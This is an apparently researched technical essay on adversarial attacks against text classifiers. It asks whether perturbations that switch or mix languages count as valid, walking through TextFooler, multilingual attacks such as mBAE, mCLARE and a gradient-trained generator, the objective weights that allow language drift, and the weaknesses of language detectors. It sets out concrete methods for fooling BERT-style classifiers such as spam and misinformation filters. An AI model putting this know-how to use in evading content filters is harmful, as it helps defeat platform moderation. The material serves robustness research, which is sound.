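# Language-consistency constraints in adversarial attacks on text: does an input that changes or mixes languages still count as a valid perturbation?

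## What makes a changed text a valid adversarial example?

A text classifier is a program that labels a text, for example marking a review as positive or negative, a message as spam or not, or a claim as credible or not. Platforms use classifiers to filter what people post, and some people want to get past them. An adversarial attack is a procedure that alters a correctly labeled text until the classifier mislabels it, while keeping the text acceptable by some stated rule. Researchers call the model under attack the victim model and the alteration a perturbation, and they often use "perturbation" for the altered text as well.

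The change can be as small as one letter. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of a short review that tells readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. BERT, a widely used language model that they had adapted to classify reviews, labelled it negative. Changing "film" to "films" turned the label positive, though any reader would still see the review as negative.

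Most of this research has dealt with English. Many classifiers now handle several languages, so an attacker can also change the language of the text or mix two languages in it, which the early work hardly considered. Whether the result counts as a successful attack depends on what "acceptable" means.

### Goals and constraints

An attacker can change an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice and still make a classifier label it differently. The image still shows the same thing, so the validity of the change is rarely in question. Text has no equivalent of these invisible changes, because a careful reader can spot even one changed letter. Anyone who designs or scores a text attack therefore has to specify which visible changes they allow.

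Morris and colleagues put this into a definition. Let F be the victim model, x an input that F labels correctly, and x_adv the changed text. A goal function G(F, x_adv) is true when the model has erred in the way the attacker wanted. Each of the constraints C_1, ..., C_n is true or false of the pair of texts. Then:

x_adv is a successful adversarial example if and only if G(F, x_adv) is true and C_i(x, x_adv) is true for every i from 1 to n.

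For a classifier, the goal is usually either any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A constraint is any further condition that the changed text must meet. Anyone can check whether an attack meets its goal by running the model. The constraints compare x with x_adv without using the model, so whether x_adv passes depends on which conditions researchers choose and how they test them.

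That choice can determine whether an attack counts as valid. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on an English-to-German translation system. The input is a cry for help from someone who says it is over 100°F. Changing the figure to 102°F makes the system write 22°C, which is a pleasant temperature. The attack fails if the meaning must stay the same, since the temperature is different, but it passes if the only requirement is that a reader notice nothing odd.

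### Four families of constraint

Morris and colleagues sort the constraints in use into four families and illustrate each by altering Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to violate it.

Semantics constraints require a perturbation to preserve the text's meaning, so changing "summer's day" to "winter's day" violates them. They are usually meant to keep the correct label the same, because a text whose meaning hasn't changed should have the same label. An exception relevant to language consistency is the task of telling Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

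Grammaticality constraints exclude ungrammatical changes such as "Shall I compares thee". They suit an attacker who wants a plagiarised essay to get past a plagiarism checker and still read as competent work. They are a poor fit for attacks based on misspelling, which generally don't use them.

Overlap constraints limit how much the changed text may differ from the original as a string. A common measure is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" differs too much from Shakespeare's line to meet any strict limit. Attacks that paraphrase whole sentences don't use overlap constraints, because a good paraphrase may share few words with its source.

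Non-suspicion constraints require that the text not look altered. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" violates them because it mixes "gonna" with "thee", even though it is grammatical and keeps the original meaning. These constraints have no fixed test because what looks suspicious varies with the setting.

### What happened when people checked

An attack can be presented as meeting all these conditions without meeting them. Morris and colleagues tested two well-known attacks that replace words with synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), deletes each word in turn to measure how much the victim model's confidence changes, then tries to replace words one by one, starting with the most influential. For each word, it gathers close synonyms and discards any that have a different part of speech or make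 the whole sentence too dissimilar to the original. It then swaps in a synonym that flips the label or, if none does, the one that lowers the model's confidence most. GeneticAttack keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the promising ones over several generations.

Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to cut BERT's accuracy on a set of film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, and their own human judges found the results acceptable. They had asked the judges whether the original and changed sentences were similar, and people tend to call two sentences similar when most of the words match. Morris and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether the changes preserved the original meaning. For each attack on each dataset, ten crowd workers rated each of 100 successful examples from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The researchers proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the threshold.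 TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

Some changed texts clearly fail as adversarial examples. One attack changed the description of a film from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, which was arguably correct because the new description reads as negative.

They then built a stricter version of TextFooler, with the same search procedure but tighter limits on word and sentence similarity and a grammar checker at each step. They set the similarity limits by asking people which substitutions kept the meaning. Ratings rose to about 4 (on one dataset, restaurant and service reviews from Yelp, they stopped at 3.94). Success rates fell from over 80% to under 20%:

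| Dataset | TextFooler's success, original constraints | Success, stricter constraints |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the drop came from one setting, the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement. Removing that limit raised the attack's success rate on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 5.8%.

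In the same experiment, GeneticAttack's search did slightly better than TextFooler's on the short film reviews when both had the same constraints. Its success rate was 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose rules and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones, though it needed over 40 times as many queries to the victim model. The higher success that TextFooler had originally reported was therefore not good evidence of a better search. Tightening the constraints lowered success by about 80 points, far more than the few points that separated the two searches. Readers can therefore learn very little about either the attack or the model from a success rate reported without its constraints.

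The required average of 4 is a proposal and is open to dispute, since a spammer may not care whether every shade of meaning survives. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, used a more lenient test of validity, which was whether readers still gave the text its original label. They surveyed 378 people on nine attacks, all in English. Readers gave the wrong label to 28.14% of the altered texts, against about 11% of unaltered ones. They labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, which is statistically no different from the result for the originals. Yet the same readers rated how well TextFooler preserved meaning at 2.47 on a scale of 1 to 4, and thought that 61.5% of its texts had been altered by a computer. So the same attack can do well on one constraint and poorly on another.

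Automatic scores and human judgement still disagree on newer attacks. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, report on a competition to fool misinformation detectors. The two entries with the highest automatic scores kept the original meaning in 11% and 7% of the examples that people checked. The entry with the lowest automatic score, which mostly swapped characters for lookalikes, kept it in 99%. The sample came from fact-checking, where changing a year is enough to change the claim, so these percentages are probably lower than other tasks would give. The second-placed team, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), report a success rate above 99% for their method in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. They also report that people judged 7% of the sampled texts to have kept the meaning,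 63% to have changed it and 30% to make no sense.

Changes that people make for their own reasons may be valid more often. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) examined naturally occurring edits to reading passages that caused models to answer questions wrongly. Human annotators could still find the correct answer in 86% of 210 such cases. The task and the test of validity were different, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the result is some reason to take seriously the changes that ordinary writers make, including switching languages.

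### Where language comes in

None of the four families explicitly covers language consistency. The closest case is "gonna" next to "thee", which mixes two periods of English and which Morris and colleagues classify under suspicion. The survey by Roth and colleagues has a different list (readability, semantics, distance, and constraints meant to improve the attack's performance), but it also omits language consistency. *Q-FAKER* (2025), a more recent attack, uses a language model to compare altered texts on naturalness, meaning preservation and grammatical correctness, but not on language consistency.

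Earlier attacks probably didn't need an explicit language constraint, because replacing words with synonyms from an English vocabulary produces English. When both the victim model and the text generator are multilingual, the output is no longer guaranteed to stay in the original language. *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty for drifting out of that language.

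Could the existing four families do the job anyway? Take a customer's review, "The food was very good", and suppose that each of these versions fools the classifier:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The meal was excellent. |
| Full translation, into Hindi | खाना बहुत अच्छा था। |
| Code-mixed, English and Hindi | The khana was very good. |
| Transliterated Hindi | Khana bahut achha tha. |

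All four roughly keep the meaning. The paraphrase is the ordinary case and raises no new problem. The full translation is grammatical by the rules of Hindi, but it fails any overlap constraint because it shares no letters with the original. The automatic score in the competition that Przybyła and colleagues ran multiplies the other terms by a character-similarity term, so this translation would score close to zero however well it preserved the meaning. Non-suspicion depends on the reader. Someone who knows only English will see at once that something is wrong, while a Hindi speaker may see a normal review.

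An overlap constraint is a poor substitute for a constraint on language. The paraphrase replaces three of the original's five words and the code-mixed version replaces one, so a strict overlap limit would reject the English sentence and accept the one containing Hindi. An attacker who works by paraphrase will also have dropped the overlap constraint already, which leaves only non-suspicion to rule out a translation.

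Code-switching is any alternation between languages, and code-mixing is alternation within one sentence, though usage varies. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) reserves "code-switching" for changes between sentences, while *MaskLID* (2024), which presents a method for detecting the languages in mixed text, uses the two terms interchangeably. Code-switching is common in multilingual communities. *A Survey of Code-switched Speech and Language Processing* (2019) cites an estimate that around 3.5% of tweets switch languages.

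In a mixed sentence, one language usually supplies the grammar. Linguists call it the matrix language, and they call the language of the inserted words or phrases the embedded language. *Methods of Automatic Matrix Language Determination for Code-Switched Speech* (2024) gives a real example from Singapore with Mandarin as the matrix language, in which a speaker asks what difference there is between someone's "study life" and "working life", using English for those phrases and the word "difference". The matrix language of "The khana was very good" is English, with one Hindi noun embedded, while "Food bahut achha tha" has the same meaning but Hindi as its matrix language. A rule that the text must stay in English might reasonably treat these last two sentences differently, and a grammaticality constraint has to specify which language's grammar applies.

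The last version is Hindi in Latin letters. Transliteration means writing a language's words in another script, and Gupta and colleagues describe it as a dominant feature of mixed text online, with a lot of variation in spelling. Here the language differs from the English original, but the script is the same. If the original had been the Hindi sentence in its usual script, only the script would have changed.

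The obvious repair is to add a fifth kind of condition, a language-consistency constraint, which holds when the changed text stays in the language of the original. To apply it automatically one needs language identification (LID), the task of predicting which language a text is in, usually with a confidence for each candidate. A model that does this is a language detector. If L(x) stands for the detector's top choice, the simplest form of the constraint is:

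C_lang(x, x_adv) is true if and only if L(x_adv) = L(x).

If the detector works, it accepts the paraphrase and rejects the full translation. But the rule assumes that every text has exactly one language, and "The khana was very good" has two. *MaskLID* treats language identification for such text as a different problem, finding more than one language in the same segment. A detector that can return only one language will probably label the sentence English and accept it, but a few more Hindi words could change the label to Hindi without changing what the sentence means or who could read it. The detector's output doesn't settle whether either sentence should count as a valid attack.

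## How does an attack keep its output in the original language?

An attack that swaps words for English synonyms stays in English without any rule about language. In their survey, Roth and colleagues separate the transformations an attack may make from its constraints, and here the transformations alone are enough. TextFooler, for example, takes its synonyms from a table of English word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together.

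Other attacks get their replacements from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks. An attack called BAE hides a word, uses BERT to generate candidates for the gap, and looks for one that makes the victim model err. BERT was trained on English text, so nearly all its candidates are English. An attack on a French classifier can use a French model instead. The documentation of TextAttack, a software library for building such attacks, has one example for a French model and another for a Chinese one, each dealing with a single language.

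Attacks that edit characters can create words that are in no table, but a dictionary can filter their output. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tests such a filter on an image generator, with attacks that change up to two characters of a caption. Without the filter, the attack turns "bear" into "beer" and "bananas" into "bandanas", and the generator correctly draws the new object. The filter rejects any edit that creates a new English word. This protects the meaning but not the language, because an edit that produced a Spanish word would pass. To keep the output in English, the filter would have to accept only English words, and it would then reject most of the misspellings these attacks depend on.

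### When the parts become multilingual

Roth and colleagues knew of no general attack on multilingual classifiers to compare with their own, so they adapted two English attacks, BAE and CLARE. Both use BERT to propose words, then use a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector, to check that the altered sentence stays close in meaning to the original. For the new versions, mBAE and mCLARE, they replaced both models with multilingual ones and removed two language-specific rules. One rule had forbidden changes to very common words such as "the", and the other had limited which parts of speech the attack could change. mBAE can only replace words or pieces of words, while mCLARE can also insert and merge them.

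An attack built from these parts can switch languages. Multilingual BERT's vocabulary covers about a hundred languages, and although it usually predicts words in the language of the surrounding text, nothing restricts it to that language. Developers train multilingual sentence encoders to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors, so a word's translation is one of the replacements most likely to pass the similarity check.

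In one example from the paper, a French customer complains that a new battery is barely better than the old one and ends with "Décevant" ("Disappointing"). mCLARE replaced that word with "Ravel", and the victim model's label changed from negative to positive. Roth and colleagues cite this as a change of language, although Ravel is also a French surname. Their detector still classified the altered review as French with 0.97 confidence, which is unsurprising since only one of its thirteen words had changed.

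An attacker can keep the output in the original language by using a tool that lets them set the output language. *IndicDetect* (2026) tests classifiers that try to tell machine-written Hindi, Telugu and Tamil from human writing. It paraphrases texts by translating them into Chinese and back with Google Translate. The second translation has a specified target language, so the method doesn't need a language detector. *DetectRL-X* (2026), a multilingual test of the same kind of classifier, also translates texts into another language and back, going through English for non-English texts and Chinese for English ones. Its three other paraphrasing methods use multilingual models to fill in blanks or rewrite the text. Without a separate check, those could drift out of the original language, as mBAE can.

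Back-translation is a weak way to search for errors, though. The translation system has no information about the victim model, so an attacker can only translate a text and see whether the label changes. Back-translation may also turn a sentence that mixed Hindi and English into Hindi only.

### Training a generator with a language detector

Roth and colleagues trained a text generator to rewrite whole sentences so that the victim model makes errors, while keeping the output in the same language as the input. They used a language detector in training. The attack is white-box, meaning that the attacker has full access to the victim model's parameters, as anyone does with a model published for download. It assumes that each input is in a single language.

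The researchers started from mT5, a model that can generate text in more than a hundred languages, and first trained it to paraphrase in English, German, French, Spanish and Arabic. The training data had 100,000 sentence pairs for each language, with both sentences in a pair in the same language. The source had about 158,000 usable sentences in English but only 6,500 in Arabic, so they evened out the numbers by repeating or discarding pairs. They kept a frozen copy of the resulting paraphraser as a reference model, then trained the working copy to attack.

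This second stage depends on gradients. A gradient measures how a small change in each of the generator's parameters would change a score, so the training procedure can move the parameters in the direction that improves the score. But in ordinary text generation, the generator computes a probability at each position for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary of about 250,000, then picks one. A tiny change in the parameters shifts the probabilities but usually doesn't change the pick, so the score stays the same and the gradient carries no information.

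The researchers got around this by using Gumbel-softmax sampling during training instead of picking a token. It adds random noise to the generator's output and gives each position a set of weights, one per token, that sum to one. The noise makes the generator explore different wordings. A temperature setting controls how evenly the weights are spread. The researchers set it to 1.1 and did not try other values. The weights form a matrix P with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token.

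The victim model, the similarity model and the language detector can't use P directly, because they divide text into different tokens from the generator's. Each of them therefore needs a vocabulary-mapping matrix. Let i stand for one of the three models. Its matrix M_i has a row for every token of the generator and a column for every token of model i. If both vocabularies contain the same token, the row has a single 1. If not, model i's tokeniser splits the generator's token into pieces, and the pieces share the weight equally. Anything left over becomes an "unknown" token. If E_i is the table of token vectors that model i uses as its input, the model receives

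W_i = P · M_i · E_i

Each row of W_i is a weighted average of token vectors. Suppose the generator gives a weight of 0.7 to the German word "hilft" ("helps") and 0.3 to the Spanish "ayuda" ("help") at one position, and the detector has both as tokens. The detector then receives 0.7 times its vector for "hilft" plus 0.3 times its vector for "ayuda". If the weight on "ayuda" rises to 0.31, that input shifts slightly, and so does the detector's confidence that the text is German. Training can trace this effect back through the multiplications to the generator's parameters, and does the same for the victim model and the similarity model.

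The drawback is that the detector receives a blend of tokens during training instead of a real sentence. When a token splits into two pieces, the mapping averages them at one position and loses their order. The paper doesn't measure how closely the detector's confidence on these blends matches its confidence on the finished text.

The paper also doesn't name the detector used in training. That detector must have token vectors, and the paper says that the models connected to the generator use a WordPiece vocabulary. The researchers scored the finished attacks with a model from the Lingua library. This was probably a different detector, which would make an output that only exploits a quirk of the training detector less likely to pass.

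### The training objective

For an original text x and an altered text x_adv, the objective combines four quantities:

- v is the fall in the victim model's confidence in the true label.
- s is the similarity of the two sentences' vectors.
- l is the language-consistency score, which is the fall in the detector's confidence in the original language.
- D_KL is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the generator's token probabilities have moved from those of the frozen paraphraser, averaged over the length of the text.

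The name of the language-consistency score is misleading, because a higher score means less consistency. If c(x) is the detector's confidence that x is in the original's language, then

l(x, x_adv) = c(x) − c(x_adv)

A fall in confidence from 0.98 to 0.60 gives a score of 0.38. Training tries to make the following sum as large as possible:

o(x, x_adv) = α_v · t(v, β_v) + α_s · t(s, β_s) − α_l · t\*(l, β_l) − α_KL · t\*(D_KL, β_KL)

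Each α is a weight and each β a threshold. The operators t and t\* switch a term off on one side of its threshold. t(a, β) equals a when a is below β and 0 otherwise, while t\*(a, β) equals a when a is above β and 0 otherwise. The published values are:

| Term | Weight, Amazon reviews | Weight, tweets | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim model (v) | 15 | 15 | 1 − 1/(number of labels) |
| Similarity (s) | 20 | 25 | 0.75 |
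| Language (l) | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Divergence (D_KL) | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The formula above differs from the published one in one sign. The paper prints a plus before the language term, which would reward the generator for leaving the original language. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the detector's stated purpose is to stop the generator from changing language, and the paper subtracts the same quantity in its text-quality score for finished outputs. Subtraction is also consistent with the operator t\*, since the only other term that uses it is the divergence, which is a penalty. The paper has at least one other such error, giving the learning rate as 0.0001 in its text and 0.00001 in its list of settings.

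The operator t also looks odd as printed. With two labels, the victim term grows until v reaches 0.5 and then drops to zero, so the formula appears to penalize an attack for succeeding too well. One would expect the term to stay at its maximum. This makes little difference to training, because the gradient past the threshold is zero in either case. The victim term therefore stops influencing the generator there, while the language penalty continues to apply.

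The threshold for v is based on how far the true label's confidence must fall to flip the label, because there is little reason to push the victim model further after that. With two labels, a fall of 0.5 from any starting confidence leaves the true label with at most 0.5, where the decision changes. With three labels, the corresponding fall is two thirds.

The divergence term also helps preserve the language. The frozen paraphraser learned to paraphrase German in German, so it presumably gives Spanish tokens a low probability in a German sentence, and a generator that favours them diverges from the paraphraser. But the penalty applies only when the divergence exceeds 2, and it covers every kind of departure from the paraphraser, including the ones an attack needs.

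Finally, the training loss adds a diversity penalty, d(B), for each batch B of examples:

L = −(average of o over the batch) + α_d · d(B)

To compute d(B), the researchers measure how similar the originals in the batch are to one another, do the same for the outputs, and average the squared differences between the two sets of similarities. If the generator gave every review the same catchphrase, its outputs would be much more alike than the originals, and the penalty would grow.

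### How much drift the weights allow

The published weights determine how much the generator can gain by drifting from the original language. The Amazon reviews have two labels, so the victim threshold is 0.5 and the victim term can't exceed 15 × 0.5 = 7.5. The language penalty is 20 times the fall in the detector's confidence, so it reaches 7.5 when confidence falls by 7.5 / 20 = 0.375. Other terms aside, a larger fall cancels anything the attack could gain from fooling the victim model. The tweets have three labels, which raises the victim term's maximum to 10 and the break-even fall in confidence to 0.5.

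Suppose that the victim model is 0.90 confident in the true label of an English review, and the detector is 0.98 confident that the review is English. Here are three invented rewrites:

| Rewrite | Confidence in true label | Confidence in English | Victim term | Language penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, all English | 0.48 | 0.93 | 6.30 | 1.00 | 5.30 |
| B, some foreign words | 0.43 | 0.68 | 7.05 | 6.00 | 1.05 |
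| C, more foreign words | 0.43 | 0.53 | 7.05 | 9.00 | −1.95 |

All three fool the victim model. The objective scores A much higher than the other two, even though they lower the victim model's confidence slightly more. B still gets a positive net score, so if the generator finds no rewrite like A, it can gain by mixing in foreign words.

Because training follows gradients, how quickly each term changes the objective matters as well as the totals. While v is below its threshold, lowering the victim model's confidence by 0.10 adds 1.5 to the objective, and lowering the detector's confidence by 0.075 subtracts 1.5. The generator can therefore gain from a small drift away from the original language if that drift lowers the victim model's confidence enough.

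The penalty also depends on the detector's confidence in the language of the original text. If that confidence is only 0.30, as it might be for a short or unusual text, it can fall by at most 0.30 and the penalty can't exceed 6, so even a complete change of language wouldn't cancel a victim term of 7.5. If the detector is more confident about the altered text than the original, l is negative and the threshold of 0 removes the penalty, but the generator isn't rewarded for the improvement.

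The language score has a different weight when the researchers decide when to stop training. Longer training makes the attack stronger and the text worse, so at intervals they generate 16 candidates for each validation example and compute

7v + 0.75s − l − 0.6D_KL

The researchers stop when the average no longer improves. At this stage, a fall of only 0.14 in the victim model's confidence would make up for the detector's confidence falling from 1 to 0. To choose the final output, the researchers drop v and keep the other weights, taking the candidate with the highest 0.75s − l − 0.6D_KL among those that have flipped the label. Language therefore counts for much more in the final choice.

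Roth and colleagues chose the training weights by random search followed by manual tuning, relying partly on their own judgement of the generated text, and repeated this for each dataset. The break-even point of 0.375 results from that tuning, and they don't present it as a limit. None of these numbers comes from a theory of how much drift is acceptable.

### What the attack achieved

The victim models were versions of multilingual DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, that the researchers had trained to classify the Amazon reviews and the tweets. They scored each attack by the share of inputs for which the altered text flipped the label and met minimum standards of similarity, fluency and language. The generator produced 32 candidates for each input, using 32 queries to the victim model. mBAE and mCLARE searched until they succeeded or reached a query limit, which the researchers varied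 from 16 to 4,096.

The results appear as curves, without a table of exact rates. The generator did much better than both baselines when queries were few. In many cases at least one baseline overtook it, but only with 512, 1,024 or more queries. Every method did poorly on Arabic, which may reflect the small amount of Arabic text in the models' training data as well as differences between Arabic and the four European languages.

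The query counts don't reflect the generator's training, which requires the victim model's gradients throughout. The baselines need no training and use only the victim's outputs. The approach is much more useful for altering many texts for one known victim model than for altering a single text.

The comparison may also favour the generator because the final scoring applied a language standard to all three methods. The generator was trained with a language penalty, but the paper describes no language check during the mBAE and mCLARE searches. In the paper's three sets of sample outputs, however, the baselines' language confidence ranged from 0.84 to 0.97, so language was probably not the main reason they failed.

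An attack that stays in the original language can still be invalid in other respects. For the French battery review, the generator produced "C'est une batterie neuve qui est bien mieux que mon ancienne batterie." The detector's confidence in French was 0.99 and the similarity score was 0.75. But the new sentence means that the battery is much better than the old one, while the customer had complained that it was barely better. The victim model switched to "positive", which is the correct label for the new sentence. The paper still lists this as a successful attack.

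The evidence that the detector itself made a difference comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what changes. Roth and colleagues trained the generator without the detector and printed two pairs of outputs:

| Original | With the detector | Without the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Super, hilft schnell | Irgendetwas, das ist schnell. | Solch ein ayuda! |
| Ces sachets sentent le plastique. | Ces sachets sont pour le plastique! | Ces sachetsgefühlt le plastique. |

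The first original is German for "Great, helps quickly". Without the detector, the generator wrote the German for "such a" and then the Spanish for "help". In the French original, some bags smell of plastic. The verb "sentir" can mean "smell" or "feel", and the generator replaced it with "gefühlt", German for "felt", and joined it to the preceding word. Each output contains a rough translation of a word in its original, the kind of change that a multilingual similarity model is poorly suited to detecting.

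These examples make it plausible that the divergence and similarity terms weren't enough to keep the output in one language. The researchers say that removing the detector "often" led to foreign words, but they tested this only qualitatively. They don't report how often it happened, how often it still happened with the detector in place, or whether the detector made the attack less successful. The outputs with the detector also have problems, since one reads "Something, that is fast" and the other says that the bags are for plastic.

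### A penalty or a gate

A weighted penalty lets a gain on one term make up for a loss on another. A hard gate doesn't, because a text that fails any condition gets nothing. The same group used a gate for an attack on English classifiers, first in a short paper by Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2022), *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, and then at full length in Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*. The reward in the longer paper is

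r(x, x_adv) = max(0, min(10, 35 · δ · v))

Here v is again the fall in the victim model's confidence, and δ is 1 if the text meets all five constraints and 0 otherwise. None of the constraints specifies which language the text must be in. They require that the altered text not contradict the original, be similar enough to it in meaning, be linguistically acceptable, have nearly the same length, and not start or end with an added contrast word such as "however".

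Suppose a sixth constraint required the detector's confidence in English to be at least 0.5, and rewrites A, B and C met the other five. All three would pass this gate too. Each lowers the victim model's confidence by more than 10/35, or about 0.29, so each would receive the maximum reward of 10, even though one is all English and another is heavily mixed. A version of C with an English confidence of 0.49 would receive nothing, whereas under the penalty, moving from 0.53 to 0.49 lowers the reward by only another 0.8 points. A gate therefore sets a firm limit, which a penalty lacks, but it gives the attack no reason to stay well inside that limit. A penalty discourages every step away from the original language.

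The choice also changes how the generator can learn. A gate has no useful gradient, since δ stays at 0 or 1 under almost every small change. For their English attack, Roth and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, in which the generator writes a sentence, receives a reward for it and becomes more or less likely to write it again. The direction depends on the reward minus a baseline, which is the average reward of recent candidates for the same original, and minus a penalty for moving away from the original paraphraser. A sentence that fails the gate has a reward of zero, so if the baseline is positive, the generator becomes less likely to repeat it. But before any candidate for that original has earned a reward, a sentence that just misses one constraint and complete nonsense both score zero, and the generator can't learn from the reward which was closer.

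An advantage of this approach is that the constraints apply to real sentences instead of blends of tokens. The attack also needs only the victim model's confidence, not access to its parameters. However, results varied a lot between training runs. In the paper's table, the best runs succeeded on 85.5% of short film reviews and 88.1% of financial news sentences, with 48 queries per input. The paper's text gives 61.9% and 82.0% instead and doesn't explain the difference. Before this training, the paraphraser succeeded on 14.5% and 11.3% with the same way of generating candidates.

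An attack's output can pass all five automatic tests and still fail to keep the correct label. Three of the researchers judged financial sentences that had passed, without knowing which method had produced them. They found that the trained generator's outputs kept the correct label in only 59% of cases, compared with 50% for the strongest competing attack. The sample was small, at 41 originals.

The English generator also changed language sometimes. In one output from training, it turned a reviewer's "ambitious and" into "ambitieux et" and left the other ten words of the sentence in English. The generator was built on T5, whose original training included English-to-French translation, which may explain the French. The researchers added constraints against some other patterns they noticed, such as very short sentences, but they allowed this one. A gate based on the detector's top-ranked language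 would probably have accepted the sentence anyway.

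## How well can a language detector enforce the rule?

A language detector usually scores a text as a whole, so a few foreign words such as "ambitieux et" can easily pass.

Most detectors rely on character n-grams, which are short runs of letters. The run "sch", for example, is common in German and rare in Spanish, so it counts as evidence for German. Roth and colleagues scored their finished attacks with the Lingua library. According to its documentation, *An accurate natural language detection library*, Lingua first uses rules to discard languages that don't fit the text's alphabet and to look for letters that only one language uses. If this leaves a single clear answer, Lingua gives it a confidence of 1. Otherwise, it estimates a probability for each remaining language from runs of one to five letters.

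Another common design, fastText, learns a vector for each run of letters and for each common word. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, set out the calculation. Each word gets a score for each language, and the text's score s_l for language l is the average over its words. The detector then converts these scores into confidences:

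P(l) = exp(s_l) / (sum of exp(s_k) over all languages k)

This step, called softmax, makes the confidences sum to one. Burchell, Birch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think* that softmax treats the languages as mutually exclusive. A detector that uses it can't be 90% confident that a sentence contains English and also 90% confident that it contains Hindi.

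Some detectors use neural networks. Google's CLD3 feeds n-grams into a small one, while others use transformers, the larger networks behind models such as BERT, which take context into account. A transformer that ends in a softmax still splits a total probability of 1 among the languages.

Averaging makes a single foreign word hard to detect. Imagine a detector that covers only English and Hindi, where each English word scores 4 points higher for English and each Hindi word 4 points higher for Hindi. If d is the average difference in favour of English, the confidence in English is 1/(1 + exp(−d)):

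| Text | Average difference (d) | Confidence in English |
|---|---|---|
| 13 English words | 4.00 | 0.98 |
| 12 English, 1 Hindi | 3.38 | 0.97 |
| 4 English, 1 Hindi | 2.40 | 0.92 |
| 2 English, 1 Hindi | 1.33 | 0.79 |
| 2 English, 3 Hindi | −0.80 | 0.31 |

Real words differ in how strongly they indicate a language, but the pattern is general. In the training objective of Roth and colleagues, one Hindi word in thirteen would lower the generator's score by about 0.3 points, while fooling the victim model can raise it by up to 7.5.

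### Short texts and close relatives

Short texts have the opposite problem. They contain few n-grams, so one unusual word can change the answer. Lingua's developer tested it on 1,000 single words, 1,000 word pairs and 1,000 sentences in each of 75 languages, taken from websites. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Language | Single words | Word pairs | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 74 | 94 | 99 |
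| English | 55 | 89 | 99 |
| Danish | 61 | 84 | 98 |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 41 | 66 | 91 |
| Norwegian (Bokmål) | 39 | 59 | 77 |
| Average of 75 languages | 74 | 89 | 96 |

The single words all had at least five letters, so detection would probably be worse on shorter words like "the". The other detectors in the comparison also did badly on single words, with FastText averaging 58% and CLD3 48%.

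Bokmål and Nynorsk are the two written standards of Norwegian, and Bokmål is very close to Danish. Lingua mislabelled nearly a quarter of complete Bokmål sentences. A language-consistency constraint that used it would therefore reject some paraphrases written entirely in Bokmål, and it might miss a Danish word in a Norwegian sentence because the two languages share so many letter patterns. Other detectors also have trouble with closely related varieties. *Overview for the Second Shared Task on Language Identification in Code-Switched Data* (Molina, Rey-Villamizar and colleagues, 2019) reports that the competing systems had more difficulty separating standard from dialectal Arabic than Spanish from English.

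Very short texts may be impossible to assign sensibly to a language. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, collected web text that native speakers had labelled in 109 languages. They dropped every line under ten characters after finding that many lines with conflicting labels were too short for a language label to be meaningful. They also tested eight detectors on this and other collections, and none did well on every kind of text.

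Informal writing lowers accuracy further. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) compared eight detectors on professional translations and on tweets, using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On the languages each detector supports, all eight scored lower on tweets, by 14 to 52 points. GlotLID, a fastText-style detector for about 2,000 languages, fell from 95.7 to 71.8. The translations and tweets cover different languages, so informal style may not account for the whole drop.

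Misspelling is one likely cause of detector errors. Burchell and colleagues describe a post in Turkish and English with stretched words such as "acilsinnnnnn" and "bursaaaaa", which one detector labelled Latvian and another a mixture of Latgalian and Wolof. An attack that misspells words could fail a language constraint for the same reason, even if every word is still recognizable as one from the original language.

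### Nine published scores

The sample outputs that Roth and colleagues print show both problems. They list three originals and one successful output from each attack, with Lingua's confidence that the output is in the original language:

| Original | mCLARE | mBAE | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| English review of a wine cooler | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| French review of a battery | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
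| German tweet about an evening's plans | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

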